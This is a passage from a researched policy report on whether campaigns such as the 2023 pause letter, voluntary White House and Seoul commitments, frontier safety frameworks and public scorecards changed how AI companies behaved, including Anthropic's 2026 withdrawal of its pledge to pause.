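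The Wall Street Journal later described Arrakis somewhat differently, as a training run in mid-2023 that tested a design for GPT-5. On either account, OpenAI was working on a new large model during at least part of the six months. Whether that breached the letter depends on whether Arrakis would have been more powerful than GPT-4, which is not publicly known. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future*, summarizing the Journal's report of December 2024, said that GPT-5 had been in the works for more than 18 months. The project therefore began in June 2023 or earlier, no more than about a month after Altman's Senate testimony. His testimony may still have been accurate, because he spoke only about training, which comes after a good deal of preparation. OpenAI had since carried out at least two large training runs, and both had fallen short of what its researchers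 wanted. Technical problems, rather than the letter, explain most of the long wait for GPT-5.

Nobody has produced a planning document from February 2023 that scheduled GPT-5 for the spring, or a later message postponing it because of the letter. Together, these would be strong evidence of an effect. The letter may still have had a small influence by leading a senator to ask the question. Once Altman had told Congress that he had no plans to train GPT-5 for six months, starting soon afterwards would have been embarrassing.

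### What the signatories wanted

Many people who signed the letter did not expect a pause. In spring 2023, Struckman and Kupiec, then students at MIT, emailed 143 early signatories for a course paper. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 of the contributors. Almost none had signed with much hope that companies would stop for six months, and some did not think a pause was the right step. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read the whole letter. A large majority did not share the fear of an apocalypse expressed in parts of the letter.

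These signatories all agreed that companies were developing AI too fast. Some signed to get the attention of regulators or the public, while others hoped to help cautious people inside the companies. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience at the University of British Columbia, said the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". He thought the companies had probably slowed down, but admitted that nobody could know whether they would have rushed even more without the letter. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone with a chance to deliver AGI would let a group of researchers get in the way.

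Only 26% of the people Struckman and Kupiec emailed contributed, and signatories with reservations may have been especially keen to explain themselves. A bigger problem is that most of the interviews took place between April 20 and May 8, when it was already obvious that no company had paused, and people can easily misremember having expected that outcome all along. Still, hindsight does not explain Vardi's objections, which were to the text itself. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent signatory, similarly admitted to the Senate that he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally", and that he cared more about keeping companies from releasing untested models to 100 million people than about stopping the training of GPT-5.

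Developers did not pause as the letter asked, but if most signatories wanted attention, that does not show that they failed. Defenders and critics of the letter have often talked past each other by considering only one of these points. The signatories' doubts may also have made the request easier to refuse. Some did not want the pause at all, and executives could have learned this by asking a few of them. Unlike the strikes and boycotts that Belfield studied, the letter also did not threaten companies with the loss of staff.

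### The organizers' accounts

Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, also says he did not expect a pause. In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), he said his main goal had been to make people feel safe asking whether AI development should slow down. He thought many had kept quiet for fear of being called Luddites. He was overwhelmed by the letter's success in meeting that goal, and pointed to Senate hearings and a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause.

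Tegmark said this in September 2023, after the six months had ended. The FAQs of March 31 are a better record of what his institute wanted at the time. In them, its "central hope" was that the companies would pause and work out together how to proceed more safely. Tegmark may have hoped for this without expecting it, so his account may be honest, but it omits the hope for a pause, which did not happen.

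In *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), published on the open letter's first anniversary, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, wrote that the companies had not paused and that "if anything they have sped up". He counted government action as the main progress, citing an executive order from President Biden that directed developers to share safety test results, a declaration on AI safety that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the European Parliament's approval of the EU AI Act. He concluded that lawmakers would have to impose safety on the companies.

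The letter may have contributed to each of these, but none of them began with it. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were alarming politicians on their own, and the organizers benefited from publishing when interest was at its peak. The AI Impacts survey in October 2023 found hardly any change among researchers.

LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman thought the letter had done harm. He told Axios, in *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, that the letter's authors had lost credibility with AI developers by implying that only they cared about humanity. Hoffman had co-founded Inflection AI, which was training large models, so the letter's request affected his own company. His claim also fits poorly with the fact that, two months after the letter, the heads of three frontier companies signed a more frightening statement about AI than anything in it.

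### Musk and the founding of xAI

Elon Musk signed the letter but started a competing AI company, xAI, the same year. This looks like a case of a safety warning backfiring.

The letter cannot have given Musk the idea for xAI, because the company's Nevada incorporation papers date from March 9, 2023, almost two weeks before the date on the letter. The press had also reported in late February that he was approaching researchers about a rival to OpenAI. He announced xAI publicly on July 12. Robertson (2026), who covered the OpenAI trial for The Verge, wrote that Musk signed the letter shortly before he incorporated xAI, which conflicts with the date on the incorporation papers.

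A more plausible suspicion is that the letter was useful to xAI because a pause would have held back OpenAI and Google, although six months would not have been long enough for xAI to catch up. The Future of Life Institute had argued that six months was too short for others to catch up, and xAI's first model, Grok, was still behind GPT-4 when it appeared in November 2023. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer, Savitt, asked Musk why he had not disclosed his plans when he signed. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories. That is a poor answer to a question about disclosure, and it suggests that he did not regard his signature as a promise about his own conduct.

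Earlier warnings may have contributed more than the letter did. In an April 2023 television interview, Musk said he would build an AI devoted to understanding the universe, then called TruthGPT, and argued that it would be unlikely to wipe out people because it would find them interesting. He also had an older reason, which was to create a counterweight to Google DeepMind. He had made that argument for OpenAI in 2015, but The Verge's *Musk says xAI probably won't be the first to get to AGI* describes an email in which he wrote that he had lost confidence in OpenAI in that role and would try to build a counterweight through Tesla. By 2023 he distrusted OpenAI as well.

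If Musk's stated reasons are true, fear of AI in the wrong hands had led him to a new AI project for the third time. He may also have had other motives. He had failed to take control of OpenAI, the company had become enormously valuable without him, and he already ran several large technology businesses that could use AI. Someone with those motives might well have founded xAI without believing, or even hearing, that AI was dangerous. When Musk's side tried to introduce testimony about AI's risks at the trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to allow it and called it "ironic" that he was building a company in the same field despite those risks (Seetharaman, Bensinger and colleagues, 2026).

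The damage is also hard to estimate. Musk said at the trial that xAI was the smallest of the main AI companies and would probably not be the first to reach AGI. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already competing hard when xAI started, so it probably affected the speed of the race less than OpenAI had in 2015.

### Why company heads sign warnings but not requests to stop

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. Its signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*), as did Hassabis and Amodei. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a Statement on Superintelligence, which none of the three signed. It called for a ban on developing AI far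 more capable than people until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

| Statement | Request | Who would have to act | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Six months without training models more powerful than GPT-4 | A few companies, at once | None signed |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction a global priority | Nobody in particular | All three signed |
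| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support | Governments, and any company pursuing it | None signed |

The simplest explanation is that signing the May statement didn't require companies to stop training models. Hassabis could sign it while his own researchers were training Gemini. The statement may even have helped the companies, since a product that might end the world sounds powerful, and critics had already said the pause letter fed such hype. Admitting the danger can also make a company look responsible, as a respected safety team can.

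The signers may have been sincere. Marcus, who had no reason to flatter Altman, sat next to him at the Senate hearing and told the senators that Altman's fear was visibly sincere. The founders of these companies believed that careful people should build dangerous AI first. On that view, a warning about extinction supports the company's purpose, while a pause could give the lead to somebody less careful. Pichai's worry about stopping alone reflects the same problem. Altman's objection to a fixed six-month pause with no test at the end was also reasonable, and he could have held it regardless of his commercial interests.

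The superintelligence statement helps separate these explanations. It had no fixed end date for Altman to object to. A ban enforced by governments would have covered every company, which should have satisfied anyone who worried only about stopping alone, and companies could have kept selling and improving existing products. If timing and coordination had been the only obstacles, at least one of the three might have signed. But by 2025 several companies were openly pursuing superintelligence, so signing would have meant accepting that the public and outside scientists could veto their main goal. The leaders may also have doubted that governments could enforce such a ban, particularly in other countries, and we can't tell from a refusal to sign which reason mattered most.

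More developer activity followed the May 2023 statement than followed the pause letter, though it is hard to say how much of it the statement caused. In early July OpenAI set up a team to work on aligning superintelligence and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, a promise it reportedly failed to keep. Later that month seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, which Aguirre dismissed as "not nearly up to the task". The White House had summoned the heads of the leading companies on May 4, before the statement appeared, so the talks were probably already under way. The signatures on the statement may have made it harder for the companies to refuse once the government asked for something specific.

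The superintelligence statement had 134,015 signatures by August 2026, about four times as many as the pause letter, but no frontier AI company had given up the goal of building superintelligence. Prominent people inside the companies called for a slower pace in 2026, but they were responding to much stronger models as well as to years of campaigning.

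## Voluntary safety commitments and whether companies kept them

Governments got more from AI companies than the pause letter did. At the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and publish safety plans. No law enforced these promises. Any credit the campaigns deserve for them is indirect, because campaigners alarmed officials, who then asked the companies to sign. The promises changed what companies did only if the companies kept them and did more than they would have done anyway.

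### What links the campaigns to the promises

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House's voluntary AI safety commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to red-team their models, share information about risks, secure model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also agreed to label AI-generated images and audio, report what their models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

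The White House summoned the heads of the leading companies about five weeks after the press began covering the pause letter. This timing is only weak evidence of a link to the campaigns, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 were also alarming officials.

The wording of the commitments is slightly better evidence that campaigns influenced them. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* notes that the companies agreed to test whether models could replicate themselves, which was mainly a worry of the AI safety movement. But the companies employed people from that movement, who could have proposed the test themselves. Other promises, such as those on bias, privacy and protecting children, addressed concerns raised by different critics.

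The July commitments covered only models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4. The pause letter had used almost the same threshold, but its signatories wanted companies to stop there, while the White House asked them to test their models and continue.

The Seoul commitments went further. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had signed them, and four more joined later. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which reproduces the text, each company would publish a framework setting out what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would keep risks below that level. If it could not, in the extreme case, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This was a conditional promise to stop, which campaigners had failed to get in 2023, but each company would set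 its own limits.

### How Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies

The most thorough check on the White House commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang and three colleagues. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each covering one part of a commitment. A company got a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met.

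The researchers collected policies, technical reports and other documents for each company, then used an AI search tool to look for anything they had missed and checked the sources it returned. They counted only what companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements.

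Small gaps between companies' scores mean little. The two scorers initially agreed 76% of the time, and random guessing on such yes-or-no questions would produce agreement about half the time, so many of the judgments were evidently difficult. Microsoft's score also differs between versions of the study, at 73% in the published one and 83% in a longer one, a difference of three indicators.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%). The average was 53% in the published results, though it ranges from 52% to 54% across versions and summaries of the study.

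| Company | First signed | Overall score | Points for protecting weights, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% | 2 |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% | 2 |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% | 1 |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% | 2 |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 67% | 1 |
| Meta | July 2023 | 67% | 0 |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53% | 0 |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | September 2023 | 50% each | 0 |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43% | 0 |
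| Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | 37% each | 0 |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% | 0 |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13% | 0 |

The six top-scoring companies are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on the safety of advanced AI. Membership itself earned points for sharing information with other companies. These six are also among the largest or most safety-focused companies on the list, and have more staff to write the kind of documents the researchers looked for.

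Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven of them scoring zero. They scored highest on labeling AI-generated content, averaging 92%, but that figure is misleading because half of the companies made no image or audio models and the researchers gave them all four points by default. Without those four indicators, Anthropic's score would fall from 80% to 77%, and Cohere's from 43% to 35%.

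The overall score also counts each indicator equally, whatever its importance. Public reporting accounts for seven of the 30 points and protecting model weights for three, so a company could score well by describing its models thoroughly and disclosing nothing about how it stops people from stealing them.

### One indicator, step by step

The companies promised to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against disloyal insiders, to protect the weights of unreleased models. Wang and colleagues turned this promise into three indicators, including whether a company had cybersecurity practices specifically for model weights.

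Wang and colleagues explain each score in the longer version of their study. Anthropic got the point because it published plans for measures such as two-party controls, which prevent one person from acting alone. Amazon got it for describing how it secures weights on its cloud service. IBM sells related security services but got nothing because it did not clearly say that it used them for its own models. Cohere also got nothing because it described its security only in general terms.

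Google also got zero, because the researchers found no information about how it protected the weights of its Gemini models during training. In January 2025 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, published or collected replies from companies about their progress, including an email from Schrantz (2025) on behalf of Amazon. In its reply, Google said it develops, trains and stores its models on its own infrastructure, where its security teams can apply a company-wide framework for securing AI.

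That reply came just after the study's cutoff and may have been too general to earn the point anyway. The zero means that Google had disclosed too little for outsiders to judge whether it kept its promise, and is not evidence that Gemini's weights were easy to steal.

### Why a high score need not be an effect of signing

A company could score well without changing anything. Anthropic got a point for advancing AI safety research because of its *Core Views on AI Safety*, which it had published in March 2023, four months before it signed. All 16 companies got a point for reporting their models' capabilities, which any company selling a product would do. Google told the Brennan Center that its commitments built on work it had begun in 2014.

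The search for evidence was not designed to separate practices companies already had from those they adopted after signing. The researchers used a search tool to find what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, about six months before the first companies signed and a year and a half before Apple did. They suspected that the July 2023 group scored higher than the September group partly because its companies' business practices already fitted the promises better.

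Some points are more likely to reflect a change. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies to get credit for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models, and that institute did not exist when they signed the commitments. Four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum the same month they promised to create or join such a group. They may have been planning it already, but the negotiations gave them a reason to finish.

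Scoring the same companies on what they had published by June 2023 would make it much easier to estimate the effect of signing. If OpenAI had already earned 20 of its 25 points by then, signing could explain at most five.

A yes-or-no score also shows little about how well a company kept a commitment. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, but Transformer cites a Washington Post report that the company rushed its testing of GPT-4o, released in 2024, into one week. OpenAI also got both points for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. In July 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked AI companies, told Transformer that OpenAI's program excluded problems with the models themselves. OpenAI may have changed the program before the study's cutoff, but his broader point was that the promise was so vague that a company could arguably keep it even with a program that had large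 gaps.

### How METR's proposal became an industry practice

The link from safety advocates to company conduct is much clearer for frontier safety frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic adopted the first framework that September and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. This history comes from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR has an interest in appearing influential, but *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) also credits it with a crucial role in popularizing the idea.

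The frameworks rely on conditional promises. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make and use a biological weapon. A model that reached it would need stronger protection against theft and misuse. If Anthropic could not provide that protection in time, it would have to stop.

This design made the idea easier to accept than the pause letter. A company could agree to stop under conditions it expected to avoid and continue training in the meantime. The design also addressed Altman's objection that a six-month pause had no test at the end.

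Anthropic (2026) claims that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. OpenAI published its version in December 2023, which fits the claim. Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic and days before the Seoul summit, so pressure from governments may have mattered as much as Anthropic's example. Both companies also employed researchers who had long worried about dangerous abilities, so they might have produced something similar without METR.

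By September 2024, only four companies had a safety framework. The Seoul signatories had promised to publish theirs before the next summit, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as February 10, 2025. Several companies published frameworks that week. This is the best evidence that a voluntary commitment changed what companies did, because a long-term trend or a gradual rise in concern would not explain why they published so close together. However, the change was in what companies published, and some may have been writing down practices they already had.

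Other companies missed the deadline. Soon afterwards, the watchdog group The Midas Project found that most of the original 16 had not met every part of the promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices such as phones.

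Three of the eight were Chinese, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the Chinese signatories had kept the promise to publish a framework. All eight had signed that promise, and nothing happened to them when they didn't publish one, although some might reply that the Seoul commitments cover only frontier models, which they did not make.

METR found that only eight of the 12 published frameworks contained the most demanding promise, which was to halt development under stated conditions. The frameworks from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI did not, although all four companies had agreed in Seoul not to develop a model at all if they could not control its risks.

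### What the frameworks required

Stelling and colleagues graded the 12 frameworks against the standards of other dangerous industries. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. Low scores are not surprising, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their standards. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so companies could have promised much more without inventing new practices.

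The most serious problem was how much discretion companies kept. They often wrote that they "may consider" a major step such as pausing, and it was unclear who had the final say. Several judged risk relative to what competitors were doing, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. Seven of the 12 companies gave internal auditors no role. An outsider would struggle to show that a company had broken such a discretionary promise, which also makes it hard to show that the promise restrained the company.

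There is some evidence that Anthropic's safety framework changed its practice. In May 2025 the company activated its third level of safeguards, including classifiers, separate AI systems that block requests and answers related to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic credits the framework with leading it to develop better safeguards. But the company is defending its own policy, and it had commercial and legal reasons to avoid helping terrorists anyway. Still, Anthropic adopted the safeguards while unsure whether its model had crossed the threshold that required them, and such caution is easier to insist on when a rule has been written in advance.

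Anthropic also keeps a public record of its revisions and lapses (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one set of tests three days late and had left basic techniques out of some others, which could have made a model look less capable than it was. It considered the added risk minimal. Someone inside the company was evidently comparing its conduct with its policy, but outsiders had to rely on the company's own account of the findings.

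### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic weakened one part of its policy in the same month it activated the new safeguards. Its security standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic extended that exception to all sophisticated insiders and called the change a minor revision. A company may learn that a standard is unrealistic only when it tries to meet it, but a promise is worth less if the company can narrow it just before it takes effect.

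Anthropic made a much larger change on February 24, 2026, when the third version of its policy dropped the pledge to pause training. The original policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, had required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Holden Karnofsky, formerly of Open Philanthropy, led the rewrite.

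Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was competition. It argued that if it stopped development while less careful companies continued, they would take the lead and it could no longer do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Pichai had made much the same objection to the pause letter three years earlier.

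Anthropic also admitted that parts of its original plan had failed. It had expected other companies and governments to act when they saw a model reach a dangerous threshold. Its models passed the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies did not clearly show that the risk was high. The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. By one outside estimate, no company could yet achieve some of the security that later thresholds would have required.

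Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals that it would grade itself on. It kept its existing safeguards and agreed to try to match any competitor that had better ones, if the cost was similar. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. This did not restore the original pledge, because any company is free to pause.

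The best independent assessment is *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund, published by the research organization GovAI. They point out that the old pledge was weaker than many people believed. The first version allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, but the second let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic had let people think the commitment was firmer.

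Williams and Freund nevertheless thought that dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They reasoned that breaking a public promise would have damaged its reputation, and that keeping it would have required a sacrifice that signaled the danger was real. In their view, publishing a report that admits to high risk while defending the release will not have the same effect. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding new reports. They argued that if the underlying problem is competition, Anthropic should be pushing harder for laws that bind everyone.

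On balance they preferred the new policy, because they thought it better to be honest than to retain a commitment Anthropic would not follow. They had never considered a pause likely. This reasonably defends the rewrite but undermines the claim that the original pledge restrained the company. A promise to pause alone matters only if rivals continue, and Anthropic withdrew its promise because rivals were likely to do so.

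Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September 2026 after working on training its models, said publicly that the company understood the stakes but was locked in a race because it believed nobody else would act responsibly (The Straits Times, *'They're playing with our lives'*, 2026). He thought no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He agreed with Anthropic that one company could not solve the problem by stopping, but he did not think this justified continuing.

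The rewrite is also in some tension with the commitments Anthropic signed in Seoul. Signatories could change their methods if they publicly explained why, which Anthropic did at length. But they had also promised not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks below their limits, with no exception for a company whose competitors were less careful.

The frameworks may last longer as legal requirements than as voluntary commitments. California now requires large developers to publish one and can fine them up to $1 million for violating it. New York has passed a similar law, and the European Union also asks for frameworks in its code of practice. Legislators had more to copy because METR and Anthropic had shown that companies could write such documents. Legal force could also make companies more cautious about what they promise, since a vague commitment is harder to violate. Anthropic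 wrote a separate document to meet its legal obligations, and its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had reached version 3.4 by November 2026 according to METR's *Published company policies*, is still voluntary.

### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (The Next Web, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). Google and Meta, which had signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments, did not sign, and neither did the United States or China.

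The signatories of the Paris Call promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to alert one another to serious incidents. Such alerts could help a company that discovers a dangerous failure, since it may be able to warn others before they repeat it. But the Paris Call sets no deadlines, so nobody will be able to show that a company missed one, as the Midas Project did after Seoul. It also sets no common limits on risk, and without them, a company that stops at a dangerous threshold can't expect its rivals to do the same.

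## Public scorecards and pressure on single companies

Even when no law enforces a company's promises, outsiders can embarrass the company for breaking them. Some groups publish grades comparing the leading AI companies. Others demand that a single company correct a particular failing. These campaigns are easier to study than a letter to the whole industry because their demands are more specific and the companies' replies are dated.

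### How grading works

Graders publish a list of criteria, collect evidence about each company, and let the company correct mistakes or supply missing evidence. They then rank the companies, and repeat the process some months later. Graders expect a low rank to put pressure on a company because its customers, recruits and investors can see it. Managers who want a higher rank can look up where their company lost points, and have until the next round to improve.

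Two scorecards have run long enough for researchers to compare results over time. University researchers, several at Stanford, produce one of these scorecards, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A foundation model is a large AI model that people adapt to many tasks. In the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the researchers said they wanted to encourage developers to share more about how they build and release these models. The researchers score only disclosure, so a company could do well by candidly describing poor practices.

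The Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter, has graded companies' safety practices since 2024. It says in the latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

### Three rounds of the Foundation Model Transparency Index

In October 2023 the researchers scored ten companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company disclosed how much hardware it had used to train its main model. They searched for the answers themselves and let the companies dispute the scores.

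The second round, in May 2024, kept the same indicators but asked companies to write their own reports, which could include information that had never been public. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that 14 of the 19 companies contacted wrote reports.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) published the third and most recent round, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, in December 2025. They rewrote most of the indicators and contacted 23 companies. Seven sent reports, half as many as the year before. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer. The researchers compiled reports on six more companies themselves, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

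| Round | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Average for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | 45 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | 52 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 38 |

### Why the average rose and then fell

The rise in 2024 is good evidence that the index changed what companies disclosed. On average, each company released new information on about 17 indicators, in a report it wrote only because the researchers asked for one. The companies might have published a little of this information that spring anyway, but probably not most of it. Some also set up internal procedures for preparing these reports.

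Some of the new information required no change in what companies did. For example, several earned points by confirming that they did not use human labor to create training data. The average may also have risen because of which companies were scored. In 2023 the researchers scored companies whether or not they cooperated, but the five that sent no report in 2024 got no score. Among the companies in both rounds, Amazon and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, started near the bottom and improved a great deal. OpenAI's score went from 48 to 49.

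Changes to the index made the 2025 drop look worse than it was. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and many of the others became stricter. For example, a company could get a point in 2024 for clearly describing several things its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A few changes made points easier to get, such as giving credit to a company that did not know its energy use but named the supplier that did. The researchers also added companies that had never taken part, and reports the researchers compiled scored about half as high as reports companies wrote. Scores for the nine companies that appeared in both rounds fell by about six points on average, compared with 17 for the index as a whole.

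Still, some companies became more secretive. On indicators that stayed the same, OpenAI named Microsoft as its computing provider in 2024 but did not disclose its provider in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. Seven of the nine companies scored lower than the year before, and Meta, which had ranked first in 2023, fell from 60 to 31.

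These companies had commercial reasons to say less. Copyright holders were suing developers over training data, and competitors could learn from details of how a model was built. Anthropic called the information proprietary on 27 of the 100 indicators. Google said its computation figures, combined with other details, could help rivals work out its methods. When disclosure became riskier for their business, the prospect of a lower score was evidently not enough to keep these companies from disclosing less.

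IBM's score, by contrast, rose from 64 to 95, the highest in the index's history. IBM sells AI mainly to other businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products and so want to know how it was made. The other two top scorers, Writer and AI21 Labs, also sell to businesses. Customer demand may therefore explain the three companies' openness better than the index does. But almost all of IBM's answers followed the format of the examples the researchers had supplied, so the index at least influenced what IBM wrote down.

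Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest companies want to avoid an especially low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle in 2025, which fits this theory. If the theory is right, scorecards are effective at getting companies to do the minimum.

The disclosures most relevant to safety were about how companies protect model weights from theft. Most companies in the White House scoring study had published nothing about this. A year later, eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index had published something, including Google. Wan and colleagues say the index led some companies to make these disclosures. But only six companies were in both studies, and Google had already described its security in general terms in its reply to the Brennan Center. Two of the researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, worked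 on both studies, so they know the evidence well but are also judging the effect of their own project.

### Grades in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute graded six companies in the first edition of its index. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C, while the others got D+ or lower and Meta failed, according to an IEEE Spectrum article excerpted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the purpose was "not to shame anybody".

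For the summer 2026 edition, the institute collected public documents and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, in areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and plans for controlling very powerful AI. Such grading takes much more judgment than checking whether a company has published a number. The panel included Stuart Russell, whom the institute had consulted on the pause letter, so a company with a bad grade could complain that campaigners for a pause had organized the grading.

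| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

Of the eight companies in both editions, one improved and four got worse. Press coverage does not seem to have helped much. The Fortune article *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) singled out Meta, DeepSeek and xAI for their poor grades in the winter edition. By the following summer, Meta had risen slightly, while the other two had dropped to an F. Grades may have fallen without the companies becoming more careless, since safeguards that were adequate for one model may deserve a lower grade on a much stronger one.

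The clearest response to the index was that more companies cooperated with it. Five answered its survey for the first time in the winter 2025 edition, which Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, called a win for transparency. The index almost certainly caused this, because the survey would not have existed without it. But this was a change in how companies dealt with the graders, and they may have answered partly to improve their grades without doing anything new.

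A better sign would be a company publishing a policy that the panel had marked it down for lacking. Whistleblowing policies are a good candidate, because they take little work to publish and tell employees how to report danger. But according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *AI Safety*, the lower-ranked companies were still behind on them in the winter 2025 edition, about a year after the first grades. No company appears to have said publicly that it adopted a new policy because of its grade.

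Meta's improvement from an F in 2024 to a D+ in 2026 is the most promising case. The institute noted that Meta had adopted provisions about losing control of its models. But Meta had also promised governments in Seoul that it would publish a safety framework, which could explain some of the improvement.

The index also seems to have done little to hold companies to the promises that campaigners valued most. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, between the two most recent editions. It kept its C+ and its first place, and had the highest grade for its safety framework. The panel accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving goalposts" by weakening their pledges, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as the report's main news. But an overall grade combines dozens of judgments, so a company can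 abandon an important commitment and make up the lost points elsewhere. Reviewers also criticized Anthropic's military work, which has little to do with whether the company would pause.

### The missing safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

A campaign aimed at one company can ask for something more specific than a better grade. In 2025 the activist group PauseAI ran such a campaign over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had made the model free for anyone to use on March 25 but published nothing about safety tests, even though it had promised in Seoul to be open about its testing and to explain whether outsiders such as governments took part.

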